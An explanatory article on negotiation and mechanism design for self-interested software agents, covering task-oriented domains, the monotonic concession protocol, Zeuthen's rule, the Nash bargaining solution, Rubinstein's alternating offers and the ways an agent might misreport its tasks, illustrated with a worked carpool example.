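# Negotiation and mechanism design among self-interested software agents

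## What does it mean for self-interested software agents to negotiate?

Automated negotiation is the study of how computer programs that work for different owners, called agents, can reach agreements. For instance, two telephone companies' computers might trade network capacity, or two people's digital assistants might schedule a meeting. The field draws on artificial intelligence for its model of a program that plans and acts towards a goal, and on game theory for the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much of the theory of how agents can share work comes from Jeffrey Rosenschein, who began working on it in 1985, and Gilad Zlotkin, his co-author from 1989 to 1996.

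*Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) uses a carpool as one illustration. A parent has three children at three different schools, and a neighbour has four children. One child from each house goes to the same school, so a single trip could serve both. Either parent can manage alone, and neither is worse off than before if they fail to agree. They might alternate days, give one parent the shared trip permanently while the other takes some of the remaining children, or toss a coin every morning.

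Suppose each parent leaves the matter to a program. The first parent's agent aims only to keep that parent's driving down and puts no value on the neighbour's time. It has a map and a list of its own family's school runs. It may also have the neighbour's list, or only what the neighbour's agent has reported. The two agents therefore have to settle how to divide the saving, possibly relying on reports that each side has a motive to falsify.

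### One designer or many

If a single engineer wrote both programs, they would not need to negotiate. The engineer would work out the cheapest set of trips and build it into both. Much of the early research on distributed AI, the branch of the field concerned with several programs working together, dealt with systems designed this way. A well-known example is the Contract Net, which Reid Smith introduced in 1978. An agent announces a task, other agents bid by stating how well they expect to perform it, and the best bidder gets the job. The bids are honest and no payment changes hands. Durfee and Rosenschein observe in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* that agents in such a system do each other's work without needing an incentive.

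Durfee and Rosenschein consider whether systems of this kind might be distinguished by assuming that the agents are benevolent, that they share a goal, or that they have the same designer. They find that none of these assumptions gives a sharp distinction. Benevolent agents can still get in each other's way, and the two sides in a wage dispute share the goal of signing a contract but disagree about its terms. An observer who saw only the agents' behaviour could not tell which kind of system had produced it. One view they present is that the difference lies in the question a researcher asks.

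Zlotkin and Rosenschein see the practical difference as one of power. A central designer who can show that some behaviour is good for the whole system can impose it. When AT&T's computers deal with MCI's, nobody has that power, and each company will build whatever serves it best. A researcher can then only shape the rules of the encounter so that every designer has a reason to adopt the desired behaviour. It is not enough for a rule to benefit everyone when all obey it, because a single agent may still gain by breaking it.

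Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth took the first step in 1985 with *Deals Among Rational Agents*, which dropped the assumption that agents are benevolent. In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, Rosenschein describes it as the first AI research to analyse encounters between agents with game theory. Its agents each made a single offer, simultaneously, and the paper mainly examined how different axioms of rationality changed their behaviour. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) returned to the standard definition of rationality and allowed several rounds of offers. In its example, two postmen start from the same post office, each with a bag of letters. Each wants only to walk as little as possible, and they can negotiate an exchange of letters before setting out. The paper also considered postmen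 who don't know what is in each other's bags, which makes it possible to lie.

The next papers covered less friendly encounters, in which one agent's presence can make another worse off. In *Cooperation and conflict resolution via negotiation among autonomous agents in noncooperative domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) redefined utility so that more such encounters could end in cooperation, and argued that even agents in conflict could cooperate part of the way. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) brought the work together. Full journal versions followed in 1996. The paper with the carpool covers the sharing of tasks, and its companion, Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, covers agents whose actions affect one another. A shorter third paper that year dealt with goals that agents can achieve in part.

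### Deals and the negotiation set

The vocabulary of these papers is easiest to learn from a numerical carpool example. Ana has children at schools X and Y, and her neighbour Ben has children at X and Z. The round trip is 6 km to X, 2 km to Y and 4 km to Z. The schools lie in different directions, so a parent who visits two of them drives the sum of their round-trip distances.

An encounter is one meeting of agents, defined by what each has to achieve. Here it is the pair of task sets *T*₁ = {X, Y} for Ana and *T*₂ = {X, Z} for Ben. A cost function *c* gives the cost to a single agent of doing any set of tasks. Doing nothing costs zero, and adding tasks never lowers the cost. Ana's stand-alone cost, the cost of doing all her tasks herself, is *c*(*T*₁) = 8, and Ben's is *c*(*T*₂) = 10.

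A deal is an agreement on who does what. In its plainest form it is a pair (*D*₁, *D*₂) of task sets that between them cover everything in *T*₁ and *T*₂. If the agents fail to agree they fall back on the conflict deal, which in task sharing means that each does its own tasks. Ana and Ben would then drive 18 km between them and go to X twice. The utility of a deal for an agent is the agent's stand-alone cost minus its cost under the deal:

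Utilityᵢ(*D*₁, *D*₂) = *c*(*T*ᵢ) − *c*(*D*ᵢ)

The conflict deal therefore has utility zero for both. There are eight ways to divide the three trips without sending two cars to the same school:

| Ana drives to | Ben drives to | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | X, Y, Z | 8 | −2 |
| Y | X, Z | 6 | 0 |
| Z | X, Y | 4 | 2 |
| X | Y, Z | 2 | 4 |
| Y, Z | X | 2 | 4 |
| X, Y | Z | 0 | 6 |
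| X, Z | Y | −2 | 8 |
| X, Y, Z | nowhere | −4 | 10 |

A deal is individually rational if it leaves no agent worse off than the conflict deal. That removes the first row, which Ben would refuse, and the last two, which Ana would refuse. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal is better for one agent and at least as good for the other. The conflict deal fails this test, since Ana and Ben both gain if Ana takes Z and Ben takes X and Y. Any deal that sends both parents to the same school also fails, because one of them could stay at home without making the other worse off. The deals that pass both tests form the negotiation set, which here is the five middle rows.

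Within that set, the parents' interests are directly opposed. Each of the five deals saves 6 km in total, so every extra kilometre Ana saves is one less for Ben. Bargaining theory is about which of these deals they will settle on. No fixed division in the table splits the saving equally, but the parents can split it equally in expectation by using a lottery to decide who drives where. If Ana drives to Z with probability ¾ and to X and Y with probability ¼, and Ben does whatever she does not, Ana expects to drive 5 km and Ben 7 km, and each expects to save 3 km.

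### Protocols, strategies and equilibrium

A protocol here is the set of rules for the bargaining, not the way computers package messages. It specifies which deals the agents may propose, in what order they make offers, and what ends the process. In the carpool, the protocol might have the parents take turns and let either of them make a take-it-or-leave-it offer at any point. A strategy is how an agent plays under those rules. One strategy is to open with a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and another is to start from one's favourite deal and concede as little as possible after each refusal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the protocol to the rules of chess and the strategy to a player's way of choosing moves.

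In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan, fixed before play begins, for every situation that might arise. A program literally follows such a plan, whereas few people negotiate that way. This difference is a large part of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's case for applying game theory to machines, though they concede that programs lack the unlimited reasoning power the theory often assumes.

They picture the theory in use at a standards meeting, where representatives of several companies agree on a description of the setting, then on a protocol, and then hear a proposal for a strategy. Nobody can force a company to build that strategy into its product, and the representatives can later program something more cunning. The proposal therefore has to hold up in what the 1989 paper calls a "meta-game" among designers.

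Game theorists have several tests of whether agents will keep to their strategies. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the others, so that no agent gains by being the only one to change. A dominant strategy meets a stricter test because it is best whatever the others do. Everyone driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium, but driving on the right is not a dominant strategy, because driving on the left is better when everyone else does. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, agents lack some information about each other, and each agent's strategy is its best reply on average, given its beliefs about what it does not know.

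Mechanism design is a branch of economics concerned with choosing rules based on the equilibria they produce. It grew out of work by Leonid Hurwicz in 1960 and 1972. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a mechanism in Hurwicz's sense is a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. A participant's type is what it privately knows; Ana's type is her list of schools. A direct mechanism asks each participant to state its type and computes the outcome from the answers, which may be false.

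A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is an equilibrium, but how strong this condition is depends on the kind of equilibrium. Hurwicz's notion requires honesty to be a dominant strategy, while Zlotkin and Rosenschein require only a Nash equilibrium, in which honesty is the best reply to an honest opponent.

The revelation principle says that any outcome agents can reach in an equilibrium of indirect bargaining can also be reached by asking them for their types, with truthful answers as an equilibrium. Given any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, suppose that an agent of type *t* sends the message *m*(*t*). We can build a direct mechanism that asks for the agent's type and, if the agent reports *t*′, produces whatever the old mechanism would have produced from *m*(*t*′). If an agent of type *t* could gain by claiming to be *t*′, it could have gained in the old mechanism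 by sending *m*(*t*′) instead of *m*(*t*). But *m*(*t*) was already its best message, so it cannot gain by lying. The new mechanism carries out the agent's old strategy for it, including any misrepresentation. This makes the agents' strategies simple but may make the mechanism complicated, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein want both to be simple.

The principle does not guarantee that a mechanism can combine honesty with other desirable properties. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, leave every participant at least as well off as if it had stayed out, and produce Pareto-optimal outcomes. Combining honesty with the other two properties requires either a narrower class of situations or a weaker equilibrium, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein use both approaches.

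A set of rules may have several equilibria, some of them wasteful, and the revelation principle does not guarantee that the players will reach a good one. Economists responded with implementation theory, which Eric Maskin began in 1977 by asking when every equilibrium of a mechanism is optimal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein relax this requirement too, and require only that at least one equilibrium be efficient, meaning it maximises the sum of the agents' utilities. They think this is enough because designers who choose the protocol together at the standards meeting can also choose the strategy together, and so steer their agents to the efficient equilibrium.

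That is a fair argument for companies that took part in the meeting or follow its published advice. It is weaker for a system that strangers can join, because a Nash equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be a best response only if the other agents also play their equilibrium strategies. Against an opponent that plays differently, the recommended strategy may do badly.

### Five criteria and six assumptions

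The representatives at the meeting still need some way to compare one mechanism with another. The two long papers of 1996 offer five criteria.

An agreement is efficient if it wastes nothing, and the main test is Pareto optimality. A secondary test is the sum of the utilities. A deal with the highest possible sum is always Pareto optimal, because any change that helped one agent without hurting another would raise the sum. (The paper on task sharing denies this, apparently by mistake; the companion paper states it correctly.) But a Pareto optimal deal need not have the highest sum. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two ways to satisfy both agents, one with roles that cost 6 and 3 and the other with roles that cost 5 each. If the roles are fixed, both are Pareto optimal, though the first has a lower total cost. If a fair coin toss assigns the roles of 6 and 3, each agent's expected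 cost is 4.5, so both prefer this to a cost of 5.

Stability means that no designer gains by departing from the recommended strategy. Efficiency depends on stability, since agents that try to outguess each other waste effort and sometimes reach a deal that is bad for both. Simplicity means that the mechanism needs little computation and few messages. Distribution means that it needs no central decision-maker, which could become a bottleneck or bring down the whole system by failing. Symmetry means that the mechanism is impartial. It may treat agents differently because one has more work to do, but not because of who manufactured them. These criteria can conflict, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein leave the designers to weigh them.

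The results also rest on six simplifying assumptions, which the state-oriented paper sets out:

1. Agents maximise expected utility. They prefer a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50.
2. Each negotiation stands alone. Agents cannot make promises about future encounters, and past conduct earns them neither trust nor punishment.
3. Designers can convert the utilities of different agents into common units.
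4. All agents can perform the same operations, at the same cost.
5. Agents keep their public commitments, and others can monitor this and enforce it if necessary.
6. Agents have no money or other means of transferring utility directly.

Lotteries depend on several of these assumptions. Ana and Ben can toss a coin over two roles only because either of them can play either role at the same cost. They care only about the average result because they maximise expected utility, and the loser still drives because commitments are binding. Lotteries also partly replace money. Ana cannot pay Ben to take the longer route, but she can accept a higher chance of driving it herself. Allowing payments leads to a different body of theory.

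The 1989 paper had a shorter list, which included the assumption that each agent knows all the relevant information. The 1996 list omits this assumption, and much of the later work concerns what happens without it.

### Three classes of domain

How well a mechanism does on the five criteria depends on the setting, or domain, in which the agents meet. Zlotkin and Rosenschein sort domains into three classes.

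In a task-oriented domain, each agent can always carry out its set of tasks alone, and its actions neither help nor hinder another agent unless the two have agreed on it. The carpool and the postmen are examples.

In a state-oriented domain, a goal is a set of acceptable states of the world, and actions can have side effects. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a couple who own one car and work in different places. Either could drive to work if the other did not exist, but taking the car has the side effect of leaving the other without it. At the weekend this side effect can be welcome, because if she drives to a baseball game, he gets the empty garage he wanted for his carpentry.

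In a worth-oriented domain, each agent rates every state of the world, so a goal can be partly achieved and agents can compromise on how much of it to give up. The papers' example is the TileWorld, a grid on which agents push tiles into holes of different values.

Each class contains the one before it, because a set of tasks is a special kind of goal and a goal is a rating with only two possible values. A mechanism that is stable and efficient when agents share tasks may be neither when they share a car, so these properties do not necessarily carry over to a wider class.

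## How do two agents agree on a division of tasks when everything is known?

Suppose Ana's agent and Ben's agent both know the map, both lists of schools and the cost of every possible trip. Neither can mislead the other, and they only have to choose one deal from the negotiation set.

### Tasks, costs and types of deal

Zlotkin and Rosenschein define a task-oriented domain by a set of all possible tasks, a list of agents, and a cost function *c* of the kind used in the carpool. The function *c* satisfies *c*(∅) = 0, and *c*(*X*) ≤ *c*(*Y*) whenever *Y* contains every task in *X*.

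The cost of a set of tasks depends only on the tasks, not on which agent does them or what other agents are doing. An agent can therefore always do its own tasks at its stand-alone cost if it reaches no deal.

In the postmen domain, roads of known length connect a set of addresses and a post office. A task is an address that an agent has to visit, and *c*(*X*) is the length of the shortest round trip from the post office through every address in *X*. Carrying and swapping letters adds nothing to this length, and a mailbox can hold any number of letters. The carpool is a postmen encounter in which each school lies at the end of its own road.

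The postmen's costs are also subadditive, so doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. A postman can always walk one round and then the other, and may find a shorter route that covers both.

The papers use three types of deal:

- A pure deal (*D*₁, *D*₂) is a fixed division of the work, like those in the carpool table.
- A mixed deal (*D*₁, *D*₂):*p* adds a lottery. With probability *p* the agents carry out the division as written, and with probability 1 − *p* they swap parts. Agent 1's expected cost is *p* *c*(*D*₁) + (1 − *p*) *c*(*D*₂), and agent 2's is *p* *c*(*D*₂) + (1 − *p*) *c*(*D*₁).
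- An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one part contains all the tasks and the other contains none. Agent 1 does everything with probability *p* and otherwise stays at home.

The lottery that gave Ana and Ben equal savings is a mixed deal. An all-or-nothing deal could give them the same expected distances, 5 km for Ana and 7 km for Ben. The whole job is 12 km, so Ana would do all of it with probability 5/12.

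### The monotonic concession protocol

Zlotkin and Rosenschein introduced a protocol in 1989 that resembles ordinary haggling. It has four rules:

1. In each round, both agents offer a deal from the negotiation set at the same moment.
2. After the first round, an agent either repeats its last offer or concedes, by offering a deal that is better for the other agent and worse for itself. It may never go back to a more demanding offer.
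3. The agents have agreed when one of them offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both have done this in the same round, the offer with the higher product of utilities wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.
4. If both agents repeat their offers in the same round, the negotiation ends in the conflict deal.

With a finite number of deals, each agent can concede only a finite number of times, so the process always ends. Endriss (2006) points out in the lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation* that an agent needs only its own utilities to check that the other side has conceded. To make a concession, however, it has to know what the other side prefers, which is one reason the protocol in this form suits only agents with full information.

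The rules don't specify when an agent should concede. An agent that concedes too readily gets a poor deal, but if it holds out too long, it may get the conflict deal, which is worth nothing.

### Zeuthen's rule

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed an answer in 1930, in a study of bargaining over wages. Let *x*₁ be agent 1's latest offer and *x*₂ agent 2's, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the two agents' utilities. Agent 1 is deciding whether to stand firm, and it thinks that agent 2 will also stand firm with probability *p*. If both do, agent 1 gets nothing. If agent 2 gives way, agent 1 gets *u*₁(*x*₁). Standing firm is therefore worth (1 − *p*) *u*₁(*x*₁) on average, while accepting agent 2's offer is worth *u*₁(*x*₂) for certain. Agent 1 should stand firm only if

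*p* ≤ (*u*₁(*x*₁) − *u*₁(*x*₂)) / *u*₁(*x*₁)

The right-hand side is agent 1's risk, the highest chance of conflict that it would accept rather than give way. The top of the fraction is what the agent loses by taking the other's offer, and the bottom is what it loses in a conflict. If an agent's own offer is worth nothing to it, it has nothing to lose, so the papers set its risk at 1.

In the Zeuthen strategy, an agent opens with the deal that is best for itself. After each round, it compares its own risk with the other agent's and concedes if its own is lower or equal. When it concedes, it makes the smallest concession that will force the other agent to concede next.

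Take a negotiation set of four deals, worth (10, 2), (8, 5), (5, 7) and (1, 9) to agents 1 and 2. The offers run as follows:

| Round | Agent 1 offers | Agent 2 offers | Risk of agent 1 | Risk of agent 2 | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 2) | (1, 9) | 0.90 | 0.78 | Agent 2 |
| 2 | (10, 2) | (5, 7) | 0.50 | 0.71 | Agent 1 |
| 3 | (8, 5) | (5, 7) | 0.375 | 0.29 | Agent 2 |
| 4 | (8, 5) | (8, 5) | – | – | Agreement |

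In round 1, agent 1 would lose 9 of its 10 units by accepting agent 2's offer, so its risk is 0.90. Agent 2 would lose 7 of its 9, so its risk is 0.78, and it concedes. Its new offer of (5, 7) strengthens its own position and weakens agent 1's, because agent 1 can now have 5 units for certain and so has more to lose from a conflict. Agent 1 then concedes, and agent 2 accepts (8, 5).

The inequality shows when an agent should stand firm given its belief about the other, but it does not establish that the agent should compare its own risk with the other's. *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1956) derives Zeuthen's rule by adding further assumptions. Endriss's slides list these as assumptions that the two agents follow identical strategies, that each correctly estimates the probability that the other will refuse, that an agent is no less likely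 to refuse when it has more to lose by accepting, and that each concedes only when this raises its expected utility.

Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, questions Harsanyi's assumption that agent 1 is certain to get the other agent's offer if it accepts. Both agents might accept at once, in which case a coin toss should decide. This changes the highest probability that agent 1 would tolerate from *Z* to *Z*/(2 − *Z*), where *Z* is Zeuthen's risk. Since *Z*/(2 − *Z*) rises whenever *Z* does, the same agent still has the lower value, and the rule still holds.

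### The Nash bargaining solution

Comparing risks turns out to be the same as comparing products. Agent 1's risk is 1 − *u*₁(*x*₂)/*u*₁(*x*₁) and agent 2's is 1 − *u*₂(*x*₁)/*u*₂(*x*₂). If we write down the condition that agent 1's risk is no higher than agent 2's and multiply out the fractions, we get

*u*₁(*x*₁) × *u*₂(*x*₁) ≤ *u*₁(*x*₂) × *u*₂(*x*₂)

So the agent whose own offer has the lower product of utilities concedes. The four deals in the example have products of 20, 40, 35 and 9. Agent 2 concedes first because 9 is less than 20, then agent 1 because 20 is less than 35, and then agent 2 because 35 is less than 40. Neither agent has to concede beyond the deal with the highest product, since offering that deal is enough to make the other agent concede. Harsanyi showed that two agents who follow Zeuthen's rule will therefore settle on that deal.

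John Nash had reached the same deal without describing any bargaining process. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what settlement two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill should expect if each fully knows the other's preferences. He required the settlement to meet these conditions:

- No other available deal is better for both.
- If the situation is symmetric, both get the same utility.
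- Removing deals that they would not have chosen anyway does not change the choice. Zlotkin and Rosenschein illustrate this with two agents who split $100 equally when they can divide it to the cent, and who should still split it equally if they can use only whole dollars.
- The units in which each person measures utility make no difference.

Only the deal with the highest product of utilities meets all four conditions. Nash's proof starts by choosing units that put this deal at the point (1, 1), so the highest available product is 1. No available deal can give the two agents utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1), weighted heavily towards (1, 1), would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the agents and has one side along the line where utilities add up to 2. If every point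 in the square were available, the first two conditions would select (1, 1). The real set of deals is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by the third condition the choice stays the same.

Because of the units condition, Nash's solution doesn't require comparing one agent's utilities with the other's. If we double all of agent 2's utilities, every product doubles, so the same deal still has the largest product.

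In his proof, Nash assumes that the available utilities form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two available points is also available. He justifies this by letting the bargainers use lotteries, such as tossing weighted coins. Pure deals do not satisfy the assumption. In the carpool, the savings that pure deals offer are symmetric between Ana and Ben, so Nash's second condition requires an equal split, but no pure deal provides one. Two outcomes, (4, 2) and (2, 4), tie for the highest product. Zlotkin and Rosenschein state that they do not assume a convex or continuous set of deals, and that they use Nash's solution as a reasonable outcome where it applies.

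### Trouble at the last step

Ties of this sort make the Zeuthen strategy unstable. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show this with two postmen who each have one letter for the same address. The negotiation set contains only two pure deals, one for each postman delivering both letters. Each first proposes that the other go. Their risks are equal, so under Zeuthen's rule both concede in the next round by offering to go, and a coin toss decides. But if one postman knows that the other follows the rule, he can do better by repeating his first offer, because the other will then concede alone and deliver both letters for certain. The strategy is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and a designer could gain by building an agent that doesn't concede in a tie.

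The carpool has the same weakness. Ana opens by asking for the whole saving of 6 km, and so does Ben. Both then concede, to deals worth (4, 2) and (2, 4). Their risks are now equal at 0.5, and one more concession from either side would end the negotiation. The kilometres that Ana and Ben save depend on their next moves:

| | Ben concedes | Ben stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ana concedes | 3, 3 (on average) | 2, 4 |
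| Ana stands firm | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein fix this by letting the agents randomise at this point. Suppose Ben concedes with probability *q*. Ana expects 4*q* km from standing firm and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) km from conceding. These are equal when *q* = ⅔, and Ben's calculation is the same, so if each concedes with probability ⅔, neither can gain by changing strategy. The 1989 paper calls this the only equilibrium, but the game has two others, in each of which one agent always concedes. Only the randomised equilibrium treats both agents alike.

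Stability reduces the parents' savings. With probability 1/9 both stand firm, drive their separate routes and waste 6 km, so each saves 2⅔ km on average instead of 3. The repair does much worse in the example with the two letters, where an agent that concedes does the whole delivery and saves nothing, which is no better than conflict. In general, if an agent gets *l* by giving way alone and *h* when the other gives way alone, stability requires its opponent to concede with probability 2*l*/(*l* + *h*). In the letters example *l* = 0, so this probability is zero, and both postmen always stand firm and both always walk. Endriss calls the Zeuthen strategy "almost" stable, and designers who use it with pure deals have to give up either stability or efficiency.

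The problem matters for current uses of the rule, since software must often choose among discrete options. *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026) uses the rule of smallest concessions to regroup a program's modules, averaging 1.24 seconds per step for a system of 113 modules. It presents the resemblance to Zeuthen's strategy as confirmation that the behaviour is rational. That claim is too strong for discrete options, because the agents may do better by departing from the strategy at the last step.

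Endriss describes a simpler, one-step protocol that avoids the trouble, and credits it to *Rules of Encounter*. Both agents propose a deal, the proposal with the higher product of utilities wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. An agent's best strategy is to propose the deal it likes best among those with the highest product. Ana would propose (4, 2) and Ben (2, 4), so with the coin toss each would save 3 km on average. If Ben asked for all 6 km, his proposal would have a product of zero, Ana's would win, and he would save only 2 km. The one-step protocol is both stable and efficient. Endriss asks in his slides why anyone would agree to use it, and he continues to study the longer protocol because it captures how people naturally negotiate. That seems a weak reason to prefer a protocol for programs, especially when both already know everything they need to compute the result.

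Zlotkin and Rosenschein define a product-maximising mechanism as a symmetric protocol together with a strategy that is in equilibrium with itself and leads to the deal with the highest product of utilities. If several deals tie, the agents take the one with the highest sum of utilities, and choose at random if there is still a tie. The results of the 1996 paper hold for every such mechanism, so they don't depend on any one protocol. The paper counts the monotonic concession protocol among these mechanisms for every type of deal, which is not quite right for pure deals, because the randomised last step sometimes ends in conflict. The later results still hold, because the one-step protocol meets the definition.

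### Why mixed deals split the saving equally

The other way to remove the tie is to let agents offer lotteries from the start. Ana and Ben can then propose a deal that saves each of them an expected 3 km. The product of their utilities is 9, higher than the 8 of the best pure deals, and no other pair of utilities has as high a product, so the tie disappears. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that the plain Zeuthen strategy is in equilibrium when agents negotiate over mixed deals. However, allowing every probability removes the guarantee that the monotonic concession protocol will end, because two agents could keep making ever smaller concessions. A practical version would therefore need a minimum step.

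The equal split is not peculiar to the carpool. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that in any two-agent task-oriented domain with subadditive costs, a product-maximising mechanism over mixed deals divides the available saving equally. They also prove that some all-or-nothing deal always has the highest product. Both results follow from a short argument. Let *W* = *c*(*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂) be the cost of having one agent do everything, and let

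*S* = *c*(*T*₁) + *c*(*T*₂) − *W*

be the surplus, which subadditivity keeps from being negative.

No deal can save more than *S*. Whatever the outcome of the lottery, the agents together do both *D*₁ and *D*₂, at a total cost of *c*(*D*₁) + *c*(*D*₂). By subadditivity this is at least *W*, so the two utilities add up to at most *S*.

All-or-nothing deals always save exactly *S*, because one agent does all the tasks at cost *W* and the other does none. The probability *p* determines only how the agents share the saving. When *p* = 0, agent 1 never works, and its utility is *c*(*T*₁), which is at least *S* because *c*(*T*₂) is at most *W*. When *p* = 1, agent 1 always does everything, and its utility is *c*(*T*₁) − *W*, which is zero or less. As *p* goes from 0 to 1, agent 1's utility therefore takes every value between *S* and 0, and agent 2 gets the rest of the saving.

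Now suppose agent 1 gets *u*. The product of utilities is at most

*u*(*S* − *u*) = *S*²/4 − (*u* − *S*/2)²

which is highest when *u* = *S*/2. An equal split of the whole surplus therefore has the highest product of any deal, and an all-or-nothing deal can always achieve it. Setting agent 1's utility *c*(*T*₁) − *pW* equal to *S*/2 gives the probability with which agent 1 should do everything:

*p* = (*W* + *c*(*T*₁) − *c*(*T*₂)) / 2*W*

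For Ana and Ben, *S* = 8 + 10 − 12 = 6 and *p* = (12 + 8 − 10)/24 = 5/12, the figure used above.

Nash found the same pattern in bargaining with money. If two people value money in proportion to its amount and can pay each other, his solution gives both the same profit. In task sharing, the lottery equalizes the agents' profits instead of a payment.

The formula depends only on the two stand-alone costs and the cost of the combined job, not on how the work could be divided between the agents. Both agents get the same saving even if one brought most of the tasks, although that agent is more likely to end up doing the work.

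The 1989 paper calls it somewhat surprising that two agents can always settle on a deal in which one of them does everything. Such a deal is as good as any other in expected distance, but agents may care about other things. Sharing the letters between two postmen may get them delivered sooner. The paper notes that this makes no difference if each postman can go home after finishing his own part. If both have to wait at the post office until the last letter is delivered, even a postman with nothing to deliver may dislike the all-or-nothing deal, and the negotiation set changes completely. The all-or-nothing deal also exposes agents to more variation. Ana drives either 12 km or nothing under it, compared with 4 km or 8 km under the earlier mixed deal. She would be indifferent between the two only if she cared solely about the average, as the theory assumes.

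### Alternating offers when delay is costly

In the monotonic concession protocol, agents lose nothing by taking a hundred rounds instead of one, and they concede only to avoid a breakdown. In real bargaining, the time taken often matters. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, observed that Zeuthen and the economist John Hicks both had wage disputes in mind, where agreements and conflicts last for some time, and he proposed combining their theories for such cases.

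*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) introduced the model that became standard. Two players have to divide a pie. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next period. Neither player is bound by earlier offers, and there is no limit on the number of periods. Each player has a discount factor, *d*₁ or *d*₂, between 0 and 1, so a slice that is worth 1 to player 1 today is worth only *d*₁ if it comes one period later.

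A Nash equilibrium is too weak a test for this game because it allows a great many outcomes, some of which rest on empty threats. For example, a player might threaten to refuse an offer that it would be better off accepting. Rubinstein therefore requires a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies remain best replies to each other from every point the bargaining could reach.

The solution comes from two conditions. Let *x* be player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and *y* player 1's share when player 2 proposes. Each player offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

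*y* = *d*₁*x* and 1 − *x* = *d*₂(1 − *y*)

Solving these gives *x* = (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂). Rubinstein proved that this is the only division a subgame perfect equilibrium can produce, and player 2 accepts it at once.

*The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations* (Kraus and Wilkenfeld, 1991) brought this model to software agents. In its example, one agent has paint, another has a brush, and they must agree on how much of a wall each will paint. This is not a task-oriented domain, since neither can do the job alone. If the paint agent moves first, and the discount factors are 0.9 for the paint agent and 0.8 for the brush agent, the paint agent offers to paint about 29% of the wall and leave 71% to the brush agent. The brush agent could refuse and reduce its share to about 64% in the next period, but the delay would exactly cancel the gain, so it accepts.

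The more patient agent does less of the work, and so does the agent that makes the first offer. With equal discount factors *d*, the agent that offers first does *d*/(1 + *d*) of the job, which is 47% when *d* = 0.9. As the loss from delay shrinks, *d* approaches 1 and each agent's share approaches half, which is also Nash's solution. The advantage of moving first violates the symmetry requirement, so Kraus and Wilkenfeld suggest tossing a coin at the start of each period to decide who makes the offer.

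The result depends heavily on how delay reduces each player's payoff. Rubinstein also considered players who each lose a fixed amount per period instead of a fixed proportion. If the first player loses less per period than the other, it gets the whole pie, however small the difference. If it loses more, it gets only a slice equal to the other's loss per period. A designer who uses alternating offers therefore has to know how each agent values time, which the monotonic concession protocol does not require.

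Kraus and Wilkenfeld extended the model to cases closer to task sharing. Agents that carry packages or blocks can divide the work in only a finite number of ways, and under suitable conditions on their preferences there is still an equilibrium with immediate agreement. An agent may also be able to leave the negotiation, for instance by buying its own brush or covering the wall with wallpaper. This threat can change how much work each agent does, but it need not delay agreement.

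Alternating offers have since become the usual protocol for negotiation between two programs, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025). But agents in that research often have incomplete information about each other, so they cannot work out Rubinstein's division and propose it in the first period.

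## How can an agent gain by misreporting its tasks?

Two programs that have just met usually know their own tasks but not each other's. In the postmen domain, both postmen have the same map, but neither can see into the other's bag, so they cannot work out the negotiation set.

### The declaration phase

The simplest remedy is to exchange the missing information. In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein added a declaration phase, which they call the "-1 phase" because it comes before the bargaining. Both agents announce their tasks simultaneously, then bargain as if the announcements were true, using any product-maximising mechanism. If an agent lies, its apparent utility, calculated from its declared tasks, can differ from its true utility, which depends on its actual tasks.

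Agents could still lie if there were no declaration phase. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that an agent can also lie implicitly, by bargaining as if it had different tasks.

Honesty is a Nash equilibrium if neither agent can gain by lying when the other tells the truth. To test this, agent A is allowed to lie and knows all of agent B's tasks, while B tells the truth and knows only what A declares. This favours the liar, so if no lie helps A even then, an agent that knows less also does best by being honest with an honest opponent, whatever it believes about that opponent's tasks.

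### Three kinds of lie

An agent can misreport a set of tasks in three ways:

- A hidden task is a real task that the agent leaves out of its declaration. The agent still has to do it, alone and at its own expense.
- A phantom task is an invented task that the agent cannot produce.
- A decoy task is an invented task that the agent can produce on demand.

Decoys are easier to create in some domains than in others. A postman can write an extra letter on the spot, and a program searching a shared database can make up an extra query, but a parent in a carpool cannot produce an extra child.

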